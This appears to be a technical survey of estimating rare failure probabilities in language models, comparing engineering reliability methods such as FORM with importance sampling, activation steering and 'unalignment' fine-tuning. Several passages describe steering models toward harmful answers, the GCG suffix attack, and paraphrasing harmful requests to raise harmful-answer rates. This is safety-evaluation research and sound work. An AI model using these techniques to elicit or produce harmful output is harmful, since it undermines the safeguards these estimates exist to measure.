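Engineers convert a continuous variable x into a standard normal one by computing u = Φ⁻¹(F(x)), where F is the cumulative distribution of x. When variables depend on each other, the Rosenblatt transformation converts them one at a time, using the distribution of each variable given those already converted. A language model computes the probability of each token given those before it, so the transformation seems well suited to text.

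The Rosenblatt transformation run in reverse is a standard way to sample text. One lists the vocabulary in some order, gives each token a stretch of the interval from 0 to 1 as long as its probability, draws a standard normal u, and picks the token whose stretch contains Φ(u). The forward direction, from text to u, fails because each token corresponds to a whole interval of u rather than a single value. OpenTURNS's *Rosenblatt Transformation*, a documentation page for a reliability software library, defines the transformation as a diffeomorphism, a smooth map with a smooth inverse. No such map exists between a discrete set of texts and a continuous space.

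A text of n tokens therefore fills a box in n dimensions, with one interval for each position. Earlier tokens affect where later intervals begin and end, but the sides of each box are still parallel to the axes. The failure set is a collection of these boxes.

In the twenty-token example, with "a" listed before "b", a position holds "b" when its coordinate exceeds 1.28. The 125,970 nearest failing points each have eight coordinates at 1.28 and twelve at zero, which puts them at a distance β = 1.28 × √8 = 3.62 from the origin. FORM estimates the failure probability as Φ(−3.62) = 1.4 × 10⁻⁴, about a third of the true value.

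This is close only by accident. Each design point lies at a corner where eight flat faces meet, so there is no tangent plane. FORM uses the plane at right angles to the line from the origin, which cuts off a probability of 1.4 × 10⁻⁴. The region where those eight coordinates all exceed 1.28 has a probability of just 10⁻⁸. FORM thus overestimates one corner by a factor of about 14,000 and ignores the other 125,969. For the second model, which has a single corner, nothing offsets the overestimate:

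| | Fails at eight or more b's | Fails when the first eight are all b's |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable failing texts | 125,970 | 1 |
| Probability of each | 2.8 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.8 × 10⁻⁹ |
| β | 3.62 | 3.62 |
| FORM estimate | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| True failure probability | 4.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ |

Corners also cause errors in engineering problems. One of Vořechovský's test cases has two normal variables and fails when one exceeds 2 and the other exceeds 5. The exact probability is Φ(−2) · Φ(−5) = 6.5 × 10⁻⁹. The nearest failing point is at a distance of √29 = 5.39, and the FORM formula gives 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ for that distance, more than five times the exact value.

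Chiron (2023), in a thesis on reliability in high dimensions, describes a method by Der Kiureghian and Dakessian for problems with several design points. The method adds an artificial bulge to the function g around each design point it finds, so that the next search ends somewhere else, and then combines the flat approximations at all the points. In the twenty-token example this would take 125,970 searches, and the result would be less accurate than using one point. The combined half-spaces contain every point whose eight largest coordinates add up to at least 10.25, and this region has a probability of roughly 10%, while the true failure probability is 0.042%.

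### The order of the vocabulary

With only two tokens, listing "b" first produces a mirror image of the same boxes and leaves β unchanged. A larger vocabulary has no such symmetry. Replace "a" with three harmless tokens, a₁, a₂ and a₃, with probabilities 0.45, 0.35 and 0.10, and leave "b" at 0.10. The model still fails at eight or more b's, so the failure probability is still 0.042%. The FORM estimate now depends on where "b" comes in the list:

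| Order of the vocabulary | Coordinates that produce "b" | β | FORM estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁, a₂, a₃, b | Above 1.28 | 3.62 | 0.014% |
| a₁, a₂, b, a₃ | 0.84 to 1.28 | 2.38 | 0.86% |
| a₁, b, a₂, a₃ | −0.13 to 0.13 | 0 | 50% |

With "b" second in the list, the origin corresponds to a text of twenty b's, which has a probability of only 10⁻²⁰ even though the origin is the point of highest density. A real tokenizer's numbering is no more related to failure than these orders are. Sorting the tokens from most to least probable would not settle the order, because "b" and a₃ are equally probable here, so both 0.014% and 0.86% would still be possible.

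The reliability literature describes a milder form of this dependence. *Do Rosenblatt and Nataf isoprobabilistic transformations really differ?* (Lebrun and Dutfoy, 2009) compares the results of converting the same variables in different orders. Its example has two exponentially distributed variables, X₁ with mean 1 and X₂ with mean 1/3, and failure occurs when 8X₁ + 2X₂ ≤ 1. A Frank copula links the variables (a copula describes how variables depend on each other, separately from their individual distributions). Converting X₁ first gives β = 1.24 and a FORM estimate of 0.107. Converting X₂ first gives β = 1.17 and an estimate of 0.122. The exact failure probability is 0.104 in both cases, because the order affects only the approximation.

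Lebrun and Dutfoy also proved that the order does not affect β when the copula is normal, which is the usual assumption in engineering. Changing the order then only rotates or reflects the coordinates, which preserves distances and curvatures. In their example with a normal copula, both orders give β = 1.30.

Their proof does not apply to text, because it assumes that the variables have a joint density, and for discrete variables the copula is not uniquely defined. Text also requires choosing an order for the positions and an order for the vocabulary at each position. Left to right is a natural order for the positions, because language models generate text that way. The vocabulary has no natural order, and in the example above the choice of vocabulary order changes the estimate by a factor of more than 3,000, compared with 14% for the choice of order in Lebrun and Dutfoy's example.

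### Design points in high dimensions

Even if tokens had smooth coordinates, the length of the text would still be a problem. Katafygiotis and Zuev (2008), in *Geometric insight into the challenges of solving high-dimensional reliability problems*, question whether the design point is significant in strongly nonlinear problems. As Chiron explains their argument, nearly all samples lie in a thin ring about √n from the origin, and the design point is usually outside it. The region around the design point therefore has almost no probability, and failures come from where the failure set crosses the ring. With twenty tokens, the design points are already noticeably closer to the origin, at 3.62, than a typical failing sample, at about 6.

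A text closely resembles the input to a structure shaken by an earthquake or turbulence, where new random values arrive at every time step. In *Rare Event Simulation*, Beck and Zuev (2015) call FORM and SORM inapplicable to such problems because the input history has so many dimensions. They also point out that the accuracy of plain Monte Carlo simulation doesn't depend on the dimension or the shape of the failure set. The same is true for discrete texts. Estimating the failure probability in the twenty-token example to within 10% takes about 240,000 random texts, whatever the order of the vocabulary.

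Design points can still be useful in high dimensions. *Implications of high-dimensional geometry for structural reliability analysis* concludes that FORM may work well in many high-dimensional engineering problems, though FORM gives no measure of its own accuracy. Robjanghvad and Youwai's 200-variable soil slope is one such problem. In *Importance Sampling in High Dimensions* (2002), Au and Beck found that sampling around design points remains usable if the covariance of the sampling distribution stays close to the identity matrix, meaning that the samples are spread about as widely as the original variables. Chiron adds that this works only when the boundary is nearly linear.

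FORM can fail even in two dimensions. Vořechovský analysed a shallow two-bar truss that can snap through under a sudden load, with a random load and a random imperfection in one bar. In standard normal coordinates, much of the failure boundary follows a circle around the origin with a radius of about 4.26, so many combinations of load and imperfection are almost equally probable ways to fail. This is a continuous version of the tie among the 125,970 texts. FORM used one of these points, at a distance of 4.38, and estimated a failure probability of 5.9 × 10⁻⁶, less than a quarter of the correct 2.6 × 10⁻⁵.

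### The most probable text and typical texts

The most probable failing text could still be informative if it resembled the other failing texts. Research on machine translation gives a reason to doubt that it does. A translation model assigns a probability to every translation of a sentence, and one would expect the most probable translation to be good. Translation systems normally look for it with beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the best partial translations at each step and can miss the most probable translation.

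In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) used an exact search to find a model's most probable German translation of each of 2,169 English sentences. Adding a word to a partial translation can only lower its probability, so the search can discard any partial translation that is already less probable than the best complete one found so far. The most probable translation was the empty string for 51.8% of the sentences, and for almost all of those longer than 40 tokens.

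Exact search therefore produced worse translations. It scored 2.1 on BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 that measures overlap with human translations, while beam search with ten candidates scored 30.3. A larger model still gave the empty translation the highest probability for 25.8% of sentences. *Digging Errors in NMT* (2021) also describes this pattern as common in translation models.

This happens largely because a text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If a good translation has 30 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.8, the translation's probability is 0.8³⁰, or about 0.12%. If the model gives a probability of 0.2% to ending the text immediately, the empty translation is more probable. Random sampling would still produce it only once in 500 attempts on average, and the other 499 would be spread over many longer texts.

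Stahlberg and Byrne confirmed that length was the main problem. When they excluded translations shorter than a quarter of the source sentence, exact search often returned translations 0.3 to 0.5 times as long as the source. When they required the same length as the human translation, exact search scored 37.9, slightly better than the 37.0 that beam search scored on the same sentences without being given the length. The most probable text can therefore be good when all the candidates have the same, sensible length. These were translation models from 2018 and 2019, and an empty answer may rarely be the most probable one for current chat models, but any model that multiplies token probabilities gives short texts this advantage.

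Fixing the length does not make the most probable text typical. In the twenty-token example, the most probable text consists only of a's, yet 88% of sampled texts contain at least one b. With 1,000 positions, the all-a text is still the most probable, but its probability is about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶, and nearly every sampled text has between 70 and 130 b's.

The most probable failure can also be atypical. If an output counts as a failure whenever it contains a certain insult, the most probable failing output may well be the insult alone, even though most failures in use occur in the middle of long answers. The earlier deletion noise example was an extreme case, because the most probable failing copy of a text was usually the empty text.

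### Using a failing text as a test case

A most probable failing text can be a useful test case even if it is a poor summary of the failure probability. It proves that the model can fail, and a developer can read it to look for the cause. Its probability is also a lower bound on the failure probability, although in the twenty-token example the failure probability is 147,000 times larger.

A failing text's high probability matters in practice when many people send exactly that text. If a chat service receives a billion prompts a day and one failing prompt has a probability of one in ten million, that prompt alone causes about 100 failures a day. It is worth fixing even if other prompts cause far more. Fixing one text helps little when the failures are spread over many texts. In the twenty-token example, it removes only one part in 147,000 of the risk, unless the fix also changes the model's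 behaviour on similar texts.

Several failing texts are more informative than one. In the example, 86% of failing texts have exactly eight b's, so any of the tied texts has a typical number of b's in an arbitrary arrangement. A developer who saw only one might conclude that the positions of the b's mattered. After seeing ten with different arrangements, the developer could guess that only the number of b's matters and compute the failure probability from that rule. Random failing texts are better for this than the most probable ones, because they include each kind of failure in proportion to how often it occurs, and their lengths are typical too. However, they are hard to obtain when failures are rare.

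A distribution, unlike a single text, can describe this failure set. In failing texts, each position holds "b" about 41% of the time, compared with the usual 10%. Raising the probability of "b" at every position when sampling therefore makes failures common without favouring any one arrangement, which is the idea behind exponential tilting. Activations are continuous, so they may still have a single nearest failing point, particularly at the last layer, where the token scores are linear in the activations.

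## Estimating rare failures by reweighting tokens

Centring an importance sampler on the design point u\*, as engineers do, amounts to multiplying the original normal density by exp(u·u\*) and rescaling it so that the total is one. This is an example of exponential tilting, which in general turns a distribution p into

q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(s(x)/T),

where s(x) is a score and T, the temperature, sets how strongly the tilt favours high scores. For a flat boundary, take s to be the distance travelled from the origin straight towards the boundary. Setting T = 1/β then puts the new centre exactly on the design point.

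The formula uses only probabilities and scores, so it also works when x is a text. It doesn't depend on the order of the vocabulary or on converting anything to normal variables. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, point out that q also maximizes the average score minus T times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from p, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Moving the mean of a standard normal to the design point gives a divergence of β²/2. Tilting raises the average score with the smallest divergence from p, much as the design point is the failure point closest to the origin.

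### Tilting the twenty-token example

In the earlier example, each of twenty positions holds "b" with probability 0.1, and the model fails when there are eight or more b's. If the score is the number of b's and T is 0.56, the tilt multiplies the odds of "b" at every position by six, which raises its probability from 0.1 to 0.4. The model then fails on about 58% of the draws, instead of 0.042%.

Each failing draw counts with its probability under p divided by its probability under q. For a text with k b's this weight is

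(0.1/0.4)ᵏ · (0.9/0.6)²⁰⁻ᵏ,

or 0.00198 for eight b's and a sixth of that for nine. The estimate is the average weight over all draws, with zero for those that don't fail. About 320 draws give 10% accuracy, compared with 240,000 for plain sampling.

The 125,970 tied texts are equally likely under q, and a few hundred draws represent them well enough, so the shifted distribution can replace a design point.

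A stronger tilt is not always better:

| Probability of "b" when sampling | Share of draws that fail | Weight of a text with eight b's | Draws needed for 10% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (no tilt) | 0.042% | 1 | 240,000 |
| 0.4 | 58% | 0.00198 | 320 |
| 0.6 | 97.9% | 0.0100 | 2,000 |
| 0.8 | 99.998% | 4.11 | 850,000 |

At 0.8 nearly every draw fails, but the estimate is worse than with no tilt. Texts with exactly eight b's account for most of the true failure probability, but the sampler now produces one only about once in 11,600 draws, and each has a far larger weight than the rest.

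Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, give a formula that separates the two effects. If a share r of the draws fails, the squared relative error of an estimate from N draws is

(1/N) · [(1 − r)/r + χ²/r].

The first term is large when failures are still scarce. The χ² in the second term measures how unevenly the sampler covers the failing texts compared with p. The two terms are 0.71 and 2.47 for the tilt to 0.4, and practically zero and about 8,500 for the tilt to 0.8.

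Tilts can also differ between positions. The second model in the earlier example fails only when the first eight positions all hold "b", which has a probability of 10⁻⁸. Raising the probability of "b" to 0.4 at every position takes about seven million draws for 10% accuracy. Raising it to 0.95 in the first eight positions and leaving the other twelve unchanged takes about 50 draws. With a real model, it is difficult to find out which tokens to favour and where.

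### A benchmark with known answers

Wu and Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, built a benchmark for this problem. The benchmark uses three small transformers, with one, two and four layers and a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens, and eight input distributions in which the token at each position is independent of the others. One distribution produces random hexadecimal strings, another produces random English words, and others produce fragments of Python code or Spanish.

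A failure here means that the model ranks a chosen target token highest as the next token. The model's ranking is deterministic, so the probability of failure is the share of random inputs that lead to the target. Wu and Hilton ran each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) inputs from each distribution to estimate these probabilities closely, then selected up to 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. A token with probability 10⁻⁹ turns up only about four times in that many inputs, so its reference value is uncertain by about 50%.

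Each estimation method gets roughly 65,536 (2¹⁶) model calls per target. Even the most common targets would appear less than once on average in that many random inputs, so counting occurrences is useless.

The benchmark scores an estimate q of a true probability p by the Itakura–Saito loss,

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

The loss depends only on the ratio of the estimate to the true probability, so a tenfold error in the same direction gives the same loss at 10⁻⁶ as at 10⁻⁹. Underestimates give a larger loss than overestimates, with 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high.

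### Two samplers over input tokens

Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) gives every position its own tilt:

qᵢ(x) ∝ pᵢ(x) · exp(sᵢ(x)/T).

Here pᵢ(x) is the original probability of token x at position i, and sᵢ(x) estimates how much putting x there would raise the target token's score. To compute sᵢ(x), the method represents each token as a vector with a 1 in that token's place and 0 everywhere else. The gradient of the target's score with respect to the vector at position i gives a linear estimate for every possible replacement at once, and sᵢ(x) is the average of the gradient's entry for x over inputs drawn from q.

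The definition is circular because q and s depend on each other. ITGIS therefore starts with no tilt and updates it over 256 batches. For each batch, it draws 256 inputs, averages their gradients and updates the tilt, using a moving average to keep the scores from changing sharply between batches. Each batch also gives an importance sampling estimate, and the final estimate is their mean.

ITGIS cannot represent combinations of tokens. Suppose the target's score is high only when the last two tokens are the same, and all tokens are equally common. Over random inputs, no token at either position gives a higher average score than any other, so ITGIS has no token to favour.

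Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) avoids this by tilting whole inputs with the target's actual score M(x):

q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(M(x)/T).

Token positions are no longer independent under this distribution, so MHIS cannot sample from it directly. Instead, it runs a Markov chain, a random walk that in the long run visits each input with its probability under q. At each step, MHIS picks a position at random, computes the gradient there, and proposes a replacement token drawn in proportion to pᵢ(x) · exp(gₓ/T), where gₓ is the gradient's entry for token x. It then accepts or rejects the proposal by the Metropolis–Hastings rule, which corrects for bias in the proposals. Wu and Hilton adapted these proposals from GCG, the suffix attack that SmoothLLM was designed to stop.

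The weights also require the constant that makes q sum to one. MHIS estimates it from the same samples, using the fact that the average of exp(M/T) under p equals one divided by the average of exp(−M/T) under q.

These are the average losses over the eight distributions:

| Model | Best constant guess | ITGIS | MHIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 2.49 | 1.37 | 1.55 |
| 2 layers | 2.59 | 1.70 | 1.65 |
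| 4 layers | 2.62 | 1.92 | 1.48 |

Both samplers do better than the constant, which stands in for plain sampling, but neither is precise. An estimate about eleven times too high, or nearly four times too low, would have a loss of 1.48.

ITGIS is better on the smallest model and MHIS on the largest, although not for every distribution. Wu and Hilton believe that larger models are harder to approximate by linear functions and react more to combinations of tokens. One distribution fits this explanation particularly well. Its inputs are lists like "A for American R for Return" that end with a random letter followed by "for". A model that has learned to copy would look up the word that followed the same letter earlier, which requires combining distant tokens. Between the one-layer and four-layer models, the loss of ITGIS rises from 0.80 to 2.30, while that of MHIS falls from 1.23 to 0.55. Across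 all eight distributions, ITGIS does better on five with one layer and three with four layers, and on the Spanish tokens it does better at every size.

### When the search finds no failing input

An importance sampling estimate is a sum over failing draws, so if neither the tilt nor the random walk reaches a failing input, the estimate is zero, whatever the true probability is. This is the discrete version of the weakness that Tit and Furon concede for attack-driven sampling of image classifiers.

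In theory the samplers are unbiased, or close to it, but a single run can still be far off. Suppose a sampler finds the failing region in one run out of a thousand. The average over many runs can still be right, because 999 estimates of zero balance one that is a thousand times too high, but a developer who runs the sampler once will almost certainly get zero.

The Itakura–Saito loss is infinite when an estimate is zero, and many estimates were zero. Wu and Hilton therefore passed every estimate x through a function axᶜ + b before scoring it, and chose a, b and c to minimize the loss for each method and distribution. To correct each token's estimate, they fitted the function using only the other tokens. But the fit still requires those tokens' true probabilities, and the constant b turns every zero into a plausible small number.

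Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody would have those true probabilities in practice. They reran the benchmark with a loss that stays finite at zero and needs no such correction. On the rarest targets, the raw estimates from both ITGIS and MHIS were often zero. The table above is therefore best read as a ranking of the two samplers, since a user without the correction would do worse than the losses in the table. Parulekar and Liu's own method, GA-AMLS, searches the space of activations instead, as does QLD, which Wu and Hilton also tested.

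Better search would help with only some targets. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function that turns any input into a scrambled string of 256 bits. Finding an input that produces one particular string is computationally infeasible, so any method based on search will return zero. Yet the probability is easy to estimate. The function's outputs behave as if they were random, so each string should appear with a probability of about 2⁻²⁵⁶. Wu and Hilton study activations, even though the token samplers scored better, mainly because reasoning about how a model works can give an estimate when no example can be found.

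They also note that any method that finds failing inputs can supply an importance sampler, provided one can compute the weights. Conversely, training a model to lower the estimated failure probability means finding failing inputs and training on them, which is ordinary adversarial training.

### Random inputs and random outputs

In the benchmark, only the input is random. A deployed chat model usually also samples each token of its answer, so the same prompt can get a safe answer a thousand times and a harmful one the next. For a fixed prompt, the failure probability is then the probability that a sampled answer is harmful.

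The two kinds of risk can produce the same overall failure rate but call for different responses. If a model always fails on one prompt in a million, an attacker who learns that prompt succeeds every time, and a developer who learns it has a specific failure to fix. If the model instead has a one-in-a-million chance of failing on any prompt, an attacker has no special prompt to find and has to keep trying.

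Defining a probability over inputs also requires choosing a distribution of inputs. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) build one from normal variables in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*. Their method, RARETRAP, draws a short standard normal vector and applies a different fixed rotation to it for each position in the prompt. It then stretches the results to match the spread of a second model's embeddings and picks the nearest token at each position. Every prompt corresponds to a flat-sided region of the normal space.

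RARETRAP uses subset simulation rather than searching for a design point in that space. Subset simulation raises the threshold for failure in stages and multiplies the conditional probabilities of passing each stage. The model under test always outputs its most probable next token, so only the prompt is random. Eshra and colleagues used as few as 200 model runs to estimate how often prompts trigger extremely long answers in ten open models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

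Choosing tokens by embedding is less arbitrary than using their numbers in the vocabulary, but the probabilities still depend on which second model supplies the embeddings. The method also doesn't ensure that the tokens form sentences. Eshra and colleagues therefore present the results as a common measure for comparing models, not as failure rates in actual use.

When the outputs are random, their distribution is the model's own, and the model computes the probability of every token it produces. Drawing an answer from the tilted distribution token by token is difficult because it requires multiplying each candidate token's probability by the average of exp(s/T) over every possible continuation of the answer. Even GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019, has about 10⁴⁷ possible continuations of ten tokens. Several methods published in 2026 avoid this calculation.

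### Rewriting answers with a Markov chain

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, borrow a technique from statistical physics called transition path sampling. It starts from a complete answer, cuts it at a random place and lets the model write a new ending. It then accepts or rejects the new version so that, in the long run, answers appear with probabilities proportional to

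p(x) · exp(−λφ(x)),

where φ is the quantity of interest and λ sets the direction and strength of the tilt. The chain works through ten increasingly strong values of λ in each direction. A reweighting method called MBAR then combines all the samples, along with some ordinary ones, into a single estimate of the original distribution. It has to estimate the normalizing constant of each tilted distribution at the same time, because none of them is known.

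Dorman and colleagues tested this on TinyStories-8M, a model with eight million parameters trained on children's stories. The rare event was a story that is hard to read according to the automated readability index, which rises with characters per word and words per sentence. For about the same number of generated tokens (400 million), the chain reached densities orders of magnitude smaller than direct sampling could. They compared their results with those from chains half as long and concluded that the estimates furthest into the tail are likely to have the right order of magnitude, though they might still change substantially.

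The hard-to-read stories were odd. In one, a character's name turns into the syllable "ru" repeated more than fifty times. The index treats this as one extremely long word, and each repetition is quite likely under the model once the pattern has begun. Tilting favors the most probable text that scores highly, and here that text scored highly because of a flaw in the index, not because the prose was difficult. Similar surprises are likely when a harm classifier is used as the score, so it is worth reading the samples as well as the estimate.

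The chain also depends on small steps that gradually improve the score. Yang and colleagues ran it on a different kind of event, where the model produces a particular unlikely word. It gave accurate results for moderately rare words but never produced the target word when its true probability was below about 10⁻⁵.

### Sampling from an altered model

Another approach is to alter the model so that it fails often, collect answers from the altered version and reweight them. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) do this by activation steering in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They take the average difference between a model's activations on harmful and harmless examples and add a multiple of this vector to the residual stream while the model writes. This makes the model unsafe, but it otherwise writes much like the original.

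Each answer's weight is a product over all its tokens, so small differences accumulate. If the altered model gives each of 200 tokens a probability 5% lower than the original does, the answer's weight is about 28,500. To limit this, Angell and colleagues mix the altered model's token probabilities with the original's. They can also switch back to the original model after the first few tokens, so that each later token multiplies the weight by exactly one. They choose the steering strength, the mixture and the switching point by searching on a tenth of the test requests, then use the same settings for all requests.

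The tests used 313 harmful requests without jailbreaks. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most probable next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it instead sampled its tokens and answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1.0% to 27.1%. Testing one answer per request is therefore a poor way to predict whether a model will give harmful answers when millions of people use it.

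Importance sampling matched the estimates from plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough for probabilities near 10⁻⁴. Estimates far below 10⁻⁴ are harder to trust. The comparison can't test them because Angell and colleagues left out requests for which 10,000 ordinary answers included no harmful ones. They report one estimate of 5.0 × 10⁻¹², which could be correct, but a sampler would also return a tiny number if it missed the most likely harmful answers.

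They also had another model, Grok-3, reword each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. For one request about spreading xenophobia, rewording raised Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer from 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ to as much as 0.19. An accurate probability for one prompt therefore doesn't reliably predict the probability for close paraphrases, and estimating an overall failure rate requires sampling both prompts and answers. Angell and colleagues show that estimates for a sample of prompts can predict the worst case among new prompts from the same source.

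Steering needs examples of the harmful behaviour, which may not exist if the failure is rare enough. Iterative Unalignment, the method of Yang and colleagues, needs no such examples because it changes the model's parameters instead. It trains the altered model to raise a surrogate, a smooth quantity that tends to rise as the failure becomes more likely. A penalty for departing from the original model's token probabilities keeps the importance weights from varying too much. Training adjusts this penalty as it proceeds, strengthening it when the importance weights in the latest batch become too uneven. The surrogate is meant to reduce the first term of their error formula, and the penalty the second.

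The main test estimated the probability that a given token appears anywhere in an answer. For 50-token answers from GPT-2 Small and probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, about 1,100 samples were enough to bring 95% of repeated estimates within a factor of ten of the true value, while plain sampling needed about 92 million. Even including the substantial compute needed to train the altered model, the method was about 950 times as efficient as plain sampling.

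The advantage was smaller for more complicated events. For five events that each required three given words to appear in any order, reweighting reduced compute, including training, by at most a factor of 11. For the most common of the five, with a probability of 0.7%, reweighting took about 150 times as much compute as plain sampling.

These tests are unusually rigorous because Yang and colleagues know the true probabilities to within a percent or two, even for the rarest tokens. They calculate them by adding up the probabilities that the model assigns to the target token at each step, whether or not it appears. But access to these probabilities also makes the tests easier than estimating real failures, because the surrogate was the target token's own average log-probability, which is almost a direct measure of how likely the event is. For a failure such as an agent deleting important data,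 somebody would have to devise a surrogate, and if it missed one of the ways the failure can happen, the estimate would probably be too low.

### Splitting promising answers

Sampling from an altered distribution risks uneven weights. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) instead generate many answers in parallel with the original model. They pause at intervals to sort the unfinished answers into groups, based on where the model's internal activations suggest each is heading. They then copy answers in small groups and drop some in large ones, so that every group continues with about the same number.

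Suppose 4 of 100 unfinished answers look promising and the other 96 do not. Each answer starts with a weight of 0.01, so the promising group has a total weight of 0.04. After the pause, each group has 50 answers but keeps its total weight, so each promising answer now has a weight of 0.04/50 = 0.0008, and each of the others has a weight of 0.96/50 = 0.0192. The estimate is the total weight of the finished answers that fail.

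Liu and colleagues prove that this estimate is unbiased however the method forms the groups, so a poor grouping only wastes effort. The weights add up to one, which rules out the huge values that can ruin an estimate from an altered model. The same answers can also be reused with a different definition of failure, whereas a model altered to favour one kind of failure may hardly ever produce another. But if none of the copies ends in a failure, this method also returns zero.

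## How activations respond to perturbation, and which activations text can produce

The half-space formula worked for image classifiers because their boundaries happened to be nearly flat. Experiments on language model activations suggest a different shape, at least for the boundary where the output starts to change noticeably. Most vectors on either side of that boundary also do not correspond to any text.

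### Activation plateaus

In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) used pairs of prompts that call for quite different continuations, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in". They took each pair's activations after the first layer and moved from one to the other in 50 small steps. At each step they inserted the intermediate vector at the last position, ran the remaining layers, and measured how far the final activation had moved. In a version of Qwen2 with 500 million parameters, the final activation hardly changed at first, jumped partway along, and then hardly changed again. The stretches with little change are called activation plateaus, and Janiak and colleagues call the areas they cover stable regions.

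When the two prompts ended in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed at a steady rate instead. Janiak and colleagues conclude that both activations probably lie in the same region. Their curves show each change as a share of the total, so a steady slope can represent a very small total change.

Janiak and colleagues repeated the test on 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts from books, using OLMo and Qwen2 models with up to seven billion parameters. The jumps were sharper in larger models and grew sharper during training, starting from almost straight curves in untrained models. A path between two prompts usually seemed to cross only one boundary, although hundreds or thousands of the network's internal gates switched sign. The stable regions therefore appear to be much larger than the small pieces on which a network is roughly linear. They saw similar results in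 several other model families but not in Gemma.

Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus*, traced the effect through GPT-2 Large. Each layer flattened the plateaus a little more and sharpened the boundary between them. Holding the outputs of the attention blocks constant made little difference, but holding the outputs of the MLP blocks constant removed the plateaus completely. (Attention moves information between positions, and the MLP blocks process each position separately.)

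Plateaus make the engineers' search for a design point harder, because the search starts by approximating g with a linear function near the origin. Suppose g falls as 1 − x³, so failure begins at x = 1. At x = 0.1 the slope is only −0.03, and the linear approximation puts the boundary at about x = 33. A step that large would land far outside the region where anyone has checked how the model behaves.

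### Single concepts and mixtures

In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) measured the shape of the plateau's edge by comparing directions that represent a concept with mixtures of two such directions. For example, they got a direction for gender by averaging the differences between the activations of matched sentences such as "He ran home" and "She ran home".

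They perturb an activation a by rotating it through an angle α towards a direction d:

a(α) = cos α · a + sin α · ‖a‖ · d⊥,

where d⊥ is a unit vector along the part of d that is at right angles to a. The rotation keeps the length of the activation constant, so any effect comes from the change of direction. They rotate the activation at an early layer, usually layer 2, and measure how far the activation at the second-to-last layer moves, taking the median over 30 short pieces of text. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest α at which this movement exceeds a threshold. For each pair of directions, they find the largest movement that each can cause on its own and set the threshold at half of the smaller one.

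Let α₁ and α₂ be the plateau-breaking angles of the two directions, and let φ set the mixture, from 0° for the first direction alone to 90° for the second alone. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim fit the plateau-breaking angle α of every mixture with the curve

(sin α · cos φ / sin α₁)ᵖ + (sin α · sin φ / sin α₂)ᵖ = 1.

This curve is a superellipse, and its exponent p describes the shape of the edge. With p = 2 it is an ordinary ellipse, and a mixture of directions breaks the plateau at the same distance as the single directions do, once each is scaled by its own sensitivity. Above 2 the curve bulges outwards, so a mixture has to go further, and as p grows the curve approaches a square. With p = 1 it is a straight line, as a half-space would produce.

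For wealth and gender in Gemma-2-9B, the best fit was p = 2.40. The results for many pairs of directions in the same model were:

| Type of direction | Mean exponent | 95% confidence interval | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts, from matched sentences | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 | 2.30 |
| Components found by a sparse autoencoder | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 | 2.19 |
| Directions optimized for a large effect (MELBO) | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 | 2.16 |
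| Differences between unrelated texts | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 | 2.02 |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 | 1.97 |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 | 2.02 |

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that splits activations into many components, only a few of which are active at a time. Principal components are the directions in which activations vary most.

Directions computed from unrelated texts are the most informative control. They are also averages of differences between real activations, but the texts in each pair share no concept, and the exponent stays near 2. Gradually rotating the concept directions towards random ones lowered the exponent from about 2.4 to about 2.0. Across six models, and with different layers, thresholds and measures of change, the mean exponent for concept directions stayed between 2.24 and 2.63. Gemma-2-9B clearly has plateaus in this test, although Janiak and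 colleagues named Gemma as an exception. The two groups used different perturbations, and possibly different versions of Gemma.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim designed the test around a theory that models represent more concepts than they have dimensions. The concepts then overlap slightly, and the model has to suppress the interference while still responding to each real concept. An exponent of 2 cannot single out more directions than there are dimensions, but a larger exponent can. In a toy network with known concept directions, the exponents were 3 to 3.4, and they fell to 2.3 to 2.6 when the test directions were somewhat misaligned. The exponents for real models may therefore be underestimates.

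They also acknowledge that plateaus could reflect a general robustness learned in training, or a tendency to pull activations back towards the region that real text occupies. In preliminary experiments, a search for directions with a high exponent found some that did not behave like concepts, so the exponent alone can't identify concept directions.

### How many nearest points the boundary has

The fitted curve also has a consequence for design points, which is an inference from the results and not a claim that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim make. If two directions are equally sensitive, an even mixture of them has to go

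2^(1/2 − 1/p)

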